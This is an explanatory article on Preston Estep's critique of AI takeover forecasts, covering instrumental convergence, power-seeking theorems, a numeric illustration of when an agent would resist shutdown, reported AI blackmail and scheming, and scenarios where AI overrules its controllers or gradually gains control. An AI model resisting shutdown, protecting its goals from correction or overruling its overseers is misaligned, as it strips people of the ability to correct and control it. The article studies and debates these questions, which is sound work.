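# Preston Estep's critique of anthropomorphic AI takeover speculation

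## What did Preston Estep set out to refute?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain decisive control over human affairs. It is hostile if it goes against human wishes and interests, and some researchers expect a hostile takeover to end in human extinction. The usual argument for expecting one starts from a claim about what any highly capable AI would do to pursue almost any goal. The American geneticist Preston Estep objects that much of this forecasting is anthropomorphic, meaning that it attributes human traits or motives to something that may not have them. He thinks forecasters assume that advanced AI will behave much like living organisms, especially humans.

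### The author and the paper

Estep earned his doctorate in genetics at Harvard, in the laboratory of the genomics pioneer George Church. He is a founder and the chief scientist of the Mind First Foundation, a non-profit that promotes the benefits of intelligence for civilisation. His public interest in AI goes back at least to 2008, when he proposed at the Singularity Summit that brain–computer interfaces could help people control AI. The Summit was the annual conference of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The three people whose arguments Estep later disputed had all been involved in the Summit. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded it, and Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro had spoken at earlier meetings.

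Estep published his critique, *Multiple unnatural attributes of AI undermine common anthropomorphically biased takeover speculations*, online in *AI & Society* on 22 November 2024. It later appeared in volume 40, issue 4, pages 2213–2228 (DOI 10.1007/s00146-024-02134-4). On 5 March 2025, a second journal, *SuperIntelligence - Robotics - Safety & Alignment*, republished it.

Estep's 2024 article is about AI takeover, not AI risk as a whole. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, separates two commonly discussed dangers. These are misuse, where people turn a powerful AI to their own harmful purposes, and takeover, which forecasters presume the AI's own goals and motivation would drive. Even on takeover, Estep has since written that nobody should dismiss AI as a threat to human existence.

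### The case for a hostile takeover

The argument Estep set out to refute developed in stages over more than half a century, and its oldest part concerns only the ability of machines. I. J. Good, a mathematician, cryptographer and former colleague of Alan Turing, presented it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

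Good thought that people would have to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, before they could build the first such machine, but the explosion would follow however the machine worked inside. He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Estep regards a docile machine as a critically important possibility. He also accepts the first half of Good's reasoning, and wrote in 2026 that the advance towards self-improving AI was "no longer merely theoretical". He disagrees with later authors about what the machine would do next.

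In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI with harmless goals would not be harmless unless its designers took great care, because sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives". He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

He argues that a system that seeks goals will tend to model its own operation and improve itself. A self-improving system will then tend to make its goals precise and represent them as a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number according to how well it meets the goals. Its behaviour will come to resemble that of the rational agent in economics. Almost all such systems will then protect their utility function from modification and prevent corruption of whatever measures their success. They will also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use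 them efficiently. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, the year of Estep's talk at the Summit.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) recast this reasoning as two theses, which he kept in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Such skill can serve any end, so he pictured intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. An extremely intelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating the decimals of pi.

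Bostrom allowed for exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible. He did not claim that engineers could easily give a superintelligent system a goal they chose. If he is right, though, nobody can infer from an AI's great intelligence that it will be benevolent or uninterested in material things.

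Taken alone, orthogonality gives a forecaster very little to go on, since the AI's goal could be almost anything. Bostrom's other thesis supplies the prediction. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different terminal goals would pursue the same instrumental goals, which are goals that an agent pursues because they help it to reach a terminal goal. In Bostrom's formulation, attaining them would raise the agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five:

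- Self-preservation, because an agent that is still around later can act later to bring its goal about.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping its terminal goals unaltered, because an agent whose goals have changed will stop working for the old ones.
- Cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning and better information improve decisions of nearly every kind.
- Technological perfection, because more efficient methods yield more of what the agent values from the same inputs.
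- Resource acquisition, because matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

Estep illustrates the logic of self-preservation with a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you cannot fetch the coffee if you are dead". This reasoning applies to a coffee-fetching robot if it has a goal and enough foresight to see that being switched off would leave the coffee unfetched, even if it has no fear of death.

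Each of the five holds only under certain conditions. Bostrom noted that an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little need for more intelligence of its own, and that an agent without cheap technology may find extra resources not worth the effort of acquiring. He expected the thesis to hold best for highly intelligent agents, because they are more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons they have.

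A superintelligent system could therefore come into conflict with people without disliking them. Bostrom argued that a system whose only terminal goal was to calculate pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself and its goal. He added in a footnote that human beings might be threats and are certainly physical resources. He granted that people might be able to arrange things so that the system calculated the most digits by promoting human welfare. But if its situation changed and it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour would change at once.

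Yudkowsky drew the bleakest conclusion, that building superhuman AI would probably lead to human extinction. In a 2023 *TIME* article, quoted by the trade publisher Information Today, he called for a halt to AI development: "Shut it all down." In 2025, after Estep's article appeared, he and his colleague Nate Soares published a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Two charges of anthropomorphism

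Estep was not the only one to connect such forecasts with anthropomorphism. Information Today mentioned Yudkowsky's article in a discussion of how false popular narratives about AI lead to misguided remedies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes anthropomorphism as a natural human tendency to project human-like qualities onto non-human entities. (A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to be useful.) Fluent language, an emotional tone or the addition of eyes to a system can trigger the tendency. Experts are prone to it too, and when they describe a system in terms of intentions and understanding, they may assume the agency that is in dispute. The paper adds that human-like performance need not come from a human-like mind.

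Someone who calls a takeover forecast anthropomorphic could mean either of two things. The complaint may be about the forecaster, who imagines a human-like mind, hungry for power or afraid to die, and treats the image as though it were evidence. Or it may be about the argument, whose conclusion follows only if the AI really has a human-like mind. A forecaster can be guilty of the first while the argument is innocent of the second, because people often say that a machine "wants" something when a plainer word would do. The reverse is also possible. An argument in the driest language may have a gap in it that only an evolved drive would fill. (An evolved drive is a motive, such as fear of death or desire for status, that natural selection built into organisms because it aided reproduction.)

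Estep recounts, for example, that critics objected to Omohundro's use of "drive", "want" and "try" because the words imply desire and motivation. Bostrom agreed that "drive" was unhelpful because it suggests a felt tug that willpower may sometimes resist. He pointed out that nobody would normally say a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return, although most people have good instrumental reasons to do it. So he wrote about instrumental values instead and left the underlying idea unchanged. The new wording addresses a complaint about how forecasters picture AI, but if Omohundro's argument had needed a human-like mind, Bostrom's version would need one too.

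It would be hard to criticize these forecasters' imagination, because they had made the same criticism themselves. The first section of Bostrom's paper is headed "Avoiding anthropomorphism". He wrote that human minds form a small and fairly tight cluster in the space of all possible minds. An AI's motives, he argued, could be far less human-like than a space alien's, because the alien would be a product of evolution and might be expected to care about food, injury or offspring. He thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values.

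He also borrowed an example from Yudkowsky. The covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists treated attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, and probably never asked what a giant insect would find attractive.

Yudkowsky and Soares have since also warned of the opposite mistake, which is to expect a machine to seem mechanical. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their book, uses the chess champion Garry Kasparov as its example. Kasparov doubted that a machine could ever write a novel or conduct an interview, and Yudkowsky and Soares guess that he expected a chess computer to play in a way that felt mechanical because it was a machine. Critics of takeover forecasts may make the same mistake if they replace the human traits in a forecast with a stereotype of machinery.

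Estep also objects to the argument itself, and no disclaimer about bug-eyed monsters can answer that objection. Some forecasters expect a superintelligent AI that has already overcome all its rivals to go on expanding through the universe. Estep calls this "a perfectly anthropomorphic expectation". He argues that limitless expansion is the default for organisms that natural selection shaped amid constant competition and threat, and that an AI with nothing left to fear might have no reason for it. Bostrom had defended the same expectation on other grounds. He argued that expansion would take little effort for a technologically mature system, which could always use surplus resources to make itself more secure. They therefore disagree about whether reasons of that kind are enough to make a system that evolution never shaped keep expanding.

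Estep argued in 2024 that predictions of a hostile takeover rely too heavily on analogies with evolved organisms. He held that digital AI differs from organisms in ways that could defuse the conflicts these predictions assume. He also extended the work of earlier critics of the orthogonality thesis, such as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had argued that some terminal goals are incompatible with high intelligence.

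Estep conceded that developers are making AI more human-like, which makes it hard to separate valid comparisons with humans from invalid ones. LLMs learn from an enormous record of human communication, which is full of people trying to stay alive. Someone who predicts that such a system will resist being shut down may be projecting a human fear onto it, or may be making a reasonable guess about what it learned from its training data.

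## Do Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments depend on human-like drives?

Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments require an AI that has a goal and can plan, but it need not fear death or want power. Most of Estep's reply to the instrumental convergence thesis concerns the separate question of whether real AI systems have the kind of goals these arguments require.

### Yudkowsky's warnings against anthropomorphism

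Yudkowsky (2006) opened a draft chapter on the risks of AI, later published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), with a section on anthropomorphic bias. He traced the bias to evolution. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human, so people learned to predict a mind by imagining themselves in its place.

People anthropomorphize a mind even when they believe it is nothing like theirs. Yudkowsky cited a 1996 experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. When people retold the stories or answered questions about them, they anthropomorphized Uncomp strongly, though less than another group anthropomorphized God.

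Like Bostrom after him, Yudkowsky treated human minds as a tiny part of the space of possible minds. He concluded that the size of this space "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning".

He also described an indirect way to make the mistake. The artist who drew the bug-eyed monster, when challenged, comes up with a neutral-sounding reason why an advanced alien would choose to re-engineer its own tastes. A critic could suspect that instrumental convergence began the same way, with forecasters first picturing a power-hungry machine and later finding reasons for it. That would be a reason to check each step of the argument carefully, but the argument could still be sound even if it began that way.

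Yudkowsky and Soares reject anthropomorphic arguments even when these favour their own conclusion. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, for example, they reject the claim that AI systems will turn on humanity out of resentment at working without pay. They expect AI to be indifferent to people and to kill them as a side effect of whatever it is pursuing. They note that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, took no pleasure in the game and had no desire to prove itself, yet behaved as though it wanted to win.

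### An illustration: when would an agent resist being shut down?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's only goal is to see a task completed. If it keeps running, the probability of success is 0.90. If its operators shut it down, the task still has a 0.10 probability of getting done some other way. Resisting the shutdown takes effort and lowers the probability of success from 0.90 to 0.85.

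| What happens after shutdown | Chance of success if the agent resists | Chance if it accepts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaces it | 0.85 | 0.10 | Resists |
| A copy with the same goal takes over | 0.85 | 0.88 | Accepts |
| A system with another goal takes over | 0.85 | 0.10 | Resists |

In the first case, the agent resists even though it doesn't value its own survival. It would behave the same way if it had never encountered the idea of death.

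The second case can arise because operators can copy a digital agent exactly, which nobody can do with a person. Most people would object to being killed even if a twin promised to finish their work. A digital agent with no evolved fear of death has no reason to prefer itself to an equally useful copy, so a forecaster would be wrong to expect it to resist being replaced. This result is fairly sensitive to how much resisting lowers the chance of success. If the reduction were less than 0.02, the agent would do slightly better by staying on, so it would resist.

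In the third case, the ability to make copies doesn't help, because a copy of the agent would pursue the old goal and the operators want a system that does something else. This case also matters most for safety, because people are most likely to shut a system down when they dislike what it is doing. The agent's reason to resist in this case is what Bostrom called goal-content integrity.

### Estep's reply: whose goal is it?

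Estep accepts the general idea of instrumental goals, but he objects that Omohundro and Bostrom presuppose what they set out to explain. On his reading, the AI must already have some minimal self-interest, or else a fixed terminal goal and an explicit utility function, before it can conclude that it should protect itself.

The illustration shows that self-interest is unnecessary, but it doesn't address the other half of the objection because it assumes the agent has a goal. Estep argues that current LLMs have no terminal goal and that their function is to help users achieve their own goals. A single model may be serving millions of people at once, and he compares it to a river, whose water is always changing.

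This is a good reason to doubt that an LLM answering questions has some grand project of its own. It is less reassuring about an LLM that works as an agent on one long task, because the agent has a goal until the task is done, even if someone else gave it that goal. Russell's coffee-fetching robot needs to stay switched on only until it has fetched the coffee, but until then it has a reason to resist being switched off. A temporary goal does make extreme behaviour less likely, since an agent that expects to finish soon has little use for a plan to dominate the world. Estep's objection is therefore a better reason to doubt that such an agent would go to extremes than to doubt that it would have a reason to resist.

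Estep acknowledges that military or intelligence work might give a model the equivalent of a terminal goal, such as winning a battle. He answers that these agencies use the same frontier models as everyone else, so a large share of the computing power goes to other things. That seems irrelevant, because if a single-minded system is dangerous, using other copies of the model for tasks such as email does not make it safer.

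### How training could produce wants

Estep adds that nobody has identified a clear mechanism by which instrumental dispositions would emerge. He had made a similar complaint in *Why we might need advanced AI to save us from doomers*, his October 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, where he charged that their argument relies on a step that amounts to "then a miracle occurs".

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer a mechanism. They use "wanting" to mean a pattern of behaviour. *Resources for Chapter 3*, in their online supplement, explains that an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings about those outcomes.

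*The Road to Wanting*, also in the supplement, gives a series of examples in which each can overcome a wider range of obstacles than the last, and its behaviour looks more like wanting. The first is a thermostat, which keeps a house within a range of temperatures but cannot predict or learn. If its thermometer sticks at a low reading, it will run the heater for ever. The second is the digger wasp. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving a wasp's cricket a few inches away each time she went into her burrow to inspect it. She dragged the cricket back and inspected the burrow again, up to forty times. A wasp in another colony stopped repeating the inspection after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight inside. The third is a beaver, which may choose different twigs when the first ones break.

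They argue that training pushes AI in the same direction. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* they consider an AI tasked with curing ageing. To succeed, it would probably have to plan, run its own experiments and persist when they failed, so a company that trains systems to solve such problems will get persistent systems. They point to a computer-security exercise in which OpenAI's o1 model showed driven behaviour, although it had been trained to solve general puzzles, not to hack.

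Their second step is that the AI may keep pursuing the wrong thing. Natural selection favoured humans who wanted good food and attractive mates because those wants led to descendants, but once humans were clever enough, they invented birth control.

This argument relies heavily on evolution, but it compares two processes that keep whatever works, so it does not necessarily confirm Estep's complaint. Yudkowsky and Soares do not assume that AI will inherit the particular wants that evolution produced, and they say the specific way humans desire things may have been a fluke.

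Small experiments support part of the mechanism. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) discusses one by Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022), who trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also came to value the keys themselves, and in environments with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. In another experiment, an agent that had learned to harvest trees where they were abundant kept cutting at full speed in new environments and destroyed the forest.

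In both cases, ordinary training produced, without anything miraculous happening, an agent that competently pursued a target its designers had not intended. Estep's charge has more force against the step from an agent that hoards keys to one that puts its misplaced goal above human survival.

### Objections that leave anthropomorphism aside

Thorstad's own criticism concerns that last gap. He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

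- *Goal Realization:* certain things, such as power, would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- *Goal Pursuit:* many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:* many are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

A forecast of catastrophe depends on the last claim, but Thorstad argues that the usual arguments support little more than the first. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

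The shutdown illustration can accommodate this point. Suppose the agent also counts disobeying its operators as a loss equal to 0.80 of the value of completing the task. Resisting is now worth 0.85 minus 0.80, or 0.05, which is less than the 0.10 it can expect from accepting shutdown. Any penalty above 0.75 would also make accepting the better choice. An agent that values more than one thing can therefore see that staying on would help with its task and still let people switch it off.

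Thorstad doubts that capable systems will be so badly misaligned that they ignore moral scruples. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that language models understand the purpose behind a badly worded instruction.

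The answer shows that the model knows what people would want. Yudkowsky and Soares never denied that a capable AI would know this. They worry, as they write in the supplement, that it "won't care what we want". A refusal in conversation is only weak evidence about what a system would do over weeks of independent work. Thorstad's stronger point is that the known examples of misdirected goals are mild and often come from very simple systems.

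#### The power-seeking theorems

Some researchers have tried to prove the convergence claim mathematically. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* roughly as follows:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and V\*(*s*) is the most total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. A state has more power if it leaves the agent better placed to achieve whatever goals it might have.

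A shutdown state leads only to itself, so it leaves one possible future, while a room with several connected states leaves more. Turner and colleagues proved that if the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first has at least as much power on "most" reward functions. "Most" here means that, across all the ways of shuffling any set of rewards among the states, at least as many favour the state with more options as favour the other. A companion theorem about actions implies that staying on tends to be optimal.

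Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes what follows from it. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wants to save the whales has reason to seek it. He then proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. Either engineers have an easy way to neutralize a dangerous AI, or a clever agent will see that all the ways of counting sheep are much the same to it, in which case the number of available states is a poor guide to what an agent wants.

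Thorstad's last objection is that no real agent acts on shuffled values. He imagines an agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 and everything else at most 2, so it prefers to be off. If the 3 is swapped with the value of a state in one of the rooms, the agent will prefer that room. But we learn little about the original agent from this swap unless its training could easily have produced the swapped values. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he does not think it was mere luck that he didn't end up with the opposite preference.

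This is a strong reply to anyone who predicts behaviour just by counting possible goals. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, who give a reason to think that training in particular will fail to produce the intended goals.

Thorstad also draws on *Instrumental divergence*, a paper by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. By Thorstad's account, Gallow used decision theory to ask what rational agents would tend to do if we assumed very little about their desires. He found that they may tend to keep their options open, but that few of the other supposedly convergent goals follow. Disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Gallow argues that predicting dangerous power-seeking requires more substantial assumptions about what the AI is like and what motivates it.

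Neither philosopher relies on the charge of anthropomorphism. Thorstad himself compares AI with humans when he says he expects experience to reduce a capable system's mistakes about its goals "much as it does in humans".

### Is reported self-preservation only mimicry?

Estep writes that by mid-2026 many publications had reported AI systems deceiving people or scheming, often to avoid being shut down. He cites a 2025 BBC headline about a system that resorted to blackmail when told it would be removed. He thinks mimicry of human behaviour in the training data explains such incidents better than planning does.

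He takes the same view of broader claims that LLMs develop values. As an example, he cites *Utility Engineering* by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, which is about "emergent value systems" in AI, and he mentions that other researchers are sceptical about emergence in general. Consistent preferences would not settle the issue, because a model could have absorbed a consistent set of values from human writing and could then plan to advance them.

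The shutdown illustration suggests a better test. Experimenters could tell a model in some trials that its replacement will pursue the same goal, and in others that it will not. A model that resists shutdown as a means to its goal should resist much less in the first group, whereas one imitating a frightened character might resist in both. Experimenters could also vary whether the model has to keep running to finish the task. A single incident cannot show whether resistance changes with these conditions.

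Even a clear result would leave some doubt, because people also make sensible plans and write about them. A model may have learned instrumental reasoning by imitating that writing, as a student learns algebra from a textbook, and the reasoning would work just as well. Estep may be right that no compelling evidence shows anything beyond mimicry, but this does not establish that mimicry is the whole explanation. Elsewhere in the paper, he says only that it might be.

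An operator who cannot switch a system off faces the same immediate problem whatever the cause, but the remedy may differ. If the model is imitating stories, developers could change the examples it learns from or train it to play a calmer character. If it resists because shutdown would defeat its goal, they need to change the goal or give the model a strong reason to accept correction. Estep concedes that imitation might be a "gateway" to real instrumental dispositions. He also allows, when discussing conflicts between competing AI agents, that in the long run it may matter little whether training, mimicry or an emergent disposition is responsible.

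### Responses to Estep's article

Estep's 2024 article appears to have drawn almost no published response. The only later citations found are his own, chiefly in the 2026 paper, which bases several claims on the article. Thorstad's bibliography does not include it, although he addresses the same thesis and cites other work from *AI & Society*. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss anthropomorphism in their supplement without mentioning Estep.

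## Could control pass to AI without a hostile takeover?

Control could pass to AI without a hostile takeover if people handed it over gradually, and Estep thinks they have already begun. In his 2024 article, he looked forward to a future shaped by humanized AI, his term for AI that has absorbed human values and behaviour, chiefly from human-written training data. Such AI would eventually make better decisions for people than they could make for themselves, and rational people would want it to have more influence. AI would end up with much of the control over human affairs, which would be a takeover, but not a hostile one as long as it served people's wishes and interests.

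### The instrumental succession thesis

In 2026 Estep explained how such a handover might work. Bostrom had expected an advanced AI to pursue five instrumental goals, and Estep pointed out that developers already pursue nearly all of them on behalf of their AI systems. They guard a model against attack and theft, make it more capable and efficient, and raise money and buy energy to run it. They do this for commercial reasons, so it doesn't matter whether the AI has any disposition to survive or grow.

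Estep acknowledges that goal-content integrity doesn't fit the pattern. Developers protect a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from outsiders, but they retrain the model when they want it to behave differently. This exception matters because people could not correct an AI that protected its goals from its developers.

In the next stage, AI takes on part of the work of improving AI. It gets better faster, which gives developers a reason to delegate more. Estep thinks an AI can inherit the dispositions behind the work through training, company practice and delegation, without anyone deliberately putting them there. In the end, the dispositions and the agency may lie entirely within the AI. He calls this the instrumental succession thesis, and contrasts it with instrumental convergence:

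| | Instrumental convergence | Instrumental succession |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's goals | One fixed terminal goal | Many passing goals that users supply |
| Who pursues the instrumental goals | The AI | People at first, then increasingly the AI |
| What protects the AI | Its own emergent drive to preserve itself | People, whose protection it increasingly emulates |
| How it gains control | By deception, then a sudden seizure of power | By gradually inheriting capability and agency |

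Critics of takeover forecasts often say that AI has only the goals people give it. Estep agrees that this is true for now, but he thinks development is gradually giving AI the capacity to act on its own.

Estep compares this transfer of control with a car that has both a self-driving system and a full set of human controls. At first the driver does everything and the system learns from every action. The system gradually takes over more of the driving, until the steering wheel and pedals no longer work. Estep calls the analogy imperfect because the real transfer is almost invisible and nobody designed it. The analogy also leaves out the passenger's choice of destination. Developers could likewise hand over nearly all the work of building AI and still decide what it is for. Estep needs a further reason to think that this decision would pass to the AI too.

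He also compares developers to parents, who would struggle to say exactly when a child's independence became important. This is an odd comparison for a critic of anthropomorphism, because children have wants of their own from the start.

Estep now concedes that nothing about succession would completely prevent an AI from developing instrumental goals of its own and launching a hostile takeover. He thinks an AI in the middle or late stages might not need a takeover, because its interests might have converged with those of its controllers. If they disagreed late in the process about shutting it down, the AI might conclude that it had the authority and the better judgement to decide. Its controllers might not want to shut it down if it was running critical infrastructure. But an AI that overruled them would be doing what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, even if it got there by a different route.

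### How much have developers handed over?

Estep's main evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

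Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, says that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google also found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counted who wrote each line, while Google counted how many changes needed a person's help. Anthropic's engineers also direct and review what Claude writes.

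Neither figure measures agency. Compilers, which translate programmers' code into processor instructions, have produced most such instructions for decades, but nobody thinks they control software companies. Who decides what to work on matters more. Anthropic reports that Claude can often work out how to reach a goal but is much weaker at choosing goals.

In one experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly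 to production-scale models.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged that Anthropic's best model in April 2026 suggested a better next step 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time, so Claude was still far from replacing good researchers.

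Other evidence also suggests that people still make many of the decisions. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. At best, the agents achieved 15% of the published technique's performance gain. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and that the company still considers humans central to AI development.

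Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that AI agents at Google DeepMind control part of the lab's computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. This is much closer to agency than writing code is. However, the lab has not said how much of the budget they control, and people still set the overall aim.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini, said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes him as calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress. Both statements can be true, because in the second he uses the term for AI that helps scientists build its successors, while Anthropic uses it for AI that could build them alone. It is harder to reconcile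 a major factor in November with no significant acceleration in October.

A person's involvement does not guarantee control, either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who receive too many requests may start approving them by default, leaving them with only nominal authority. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck, and a Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. One employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

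In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes a less visible way to lose control. An AI with no vote on a decision might still select the options people see, so they never learn what it left out. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. Google's 88% would be more reassuring with a count of how often people overruled the AI.

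All of this concerns work and decisions, but Estep also predicts that AI will acquire a disposition to protect and extend itself. That prediction cannot be tested with statistics about who writes the code.

### Would an AI with no rivals stop expanding?

Estep thinks succession could naturally end in a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agent at the top. He does not assume this would be a disaster. Once other AI systems and humans posed no serious threat, the singleton's goal of self-preservation would be satisfied. It could estimate the remaining dangers and maintain a small defence against them without using much of the Earth's resources.

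He argues that people should assume by default that the singleton would not expand destructively, unless it regarded humans as a threat or its need for resources grew until people could no longer live on Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of their online supplement, that a superintelligence would care about many strange things, perhaps millions. No amount of resources would fully satisfy some of its preferences. It would want to be safe, but once safe, it would pursue everything else it wanted.

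Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small defence gives a singleton a 99.990% chance of surviving the next million years, and that taking over the rest of the Earth would raise this to 99.991%. If it values only survival, it should stay where it is whenever the attempt itself would reduce its chance of survival by more than the 0.001 percentage points it stands to gain. If it also values calculating as many digits of pi as possible, more computers would be worth having even if they didn't make it safer.

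The two sides therefore disagree about whether the AI would have any open-ended preferences. Estep's argument also depends on expansion having some drawback or risk, because otherwise even an AI that cared only about survival would expand for the small gain.

Estep doubts that current LLMs have such open-ended preferences, because the models serve their users' goals. But those goals can be open-ended too. A company can always want more profit, and a medical charity more research. An AI that served millions of such users could need ever more resources without wanting anything for itself. Its users would presumably object before it made the Earth uninhabitable, so the danger depends on whether they could still stop it.

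Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI with its own goals would wait for a slow handover. They argue that it would prefer a plan that takes a week to one that takes a century, because the shorter plan leaves less time for something to go wrong. A transfer that began gradually could end abruptly once the AI could finish it.

### Estep's proposals for merger

Estep wants humans to merge with AI as a hedge against extinction, and against irrelevance once AI surpasses them at nearly everything that gives them fulfilment. He regards LLMs as an early stage of this merger because developers build them from human communication. Later hybrids might represent one person or a group of any size, and need not resemble biological humans. He thinks merger deserves at least as much investment as more conventional approaches to AI safety, and suggests asking AI systems to design the technology.

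"Merger" here refers both to AI models learning from people's writing and to future human-AI hybrids, which are very different things. A person whose writing trained a model has no say in what the model does. Any protection that merger offers would therefore have to come from the hybrids, and Estep leaves their design largely to AI.

Closer partnership could also make matters worse. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. If the humans in these teams give up much of their judgement but the teams still outperform people working without AI, economically and culturally important work could drift away from human values.

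Estep also suggests merging the major AI systems into one coordinated global architecture to end destructive competition between them. He would keep humans in the loop at first and have governments regulate the conduct of AI companies, states and AI systems. But he advises against "unnecessary guardrails or technical blocks" to the growth of AI capabilities or to communication that would let separate systems merge. Few people would defend unnecessary guardrails, so the effect of this advice depends on which ones he thinks are necessary.

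If Estep is wrong about the satisfied singleton, merging the major systems would leave no rival that could help people resist the merged system. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a coalition of superintelligences to keep out newcomers, because each new member would reduce the others' share of resources. By their reasoning, humans would need a secure place in the coalition from the beginning.

Anthropic draws a more cautious conclusion from the progress Estep cites. It wants the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, so society and alignment research can keep up. It warns that the rare cases of misalignment in current models could compound as models build their successors.

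### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a similar handover as a potential existential catastrophe. In their account, no AI has to seek power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending equals around 70% of output. If AI replaced most workers, people would lose their main source of income and much of their influence over what the economy produces. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

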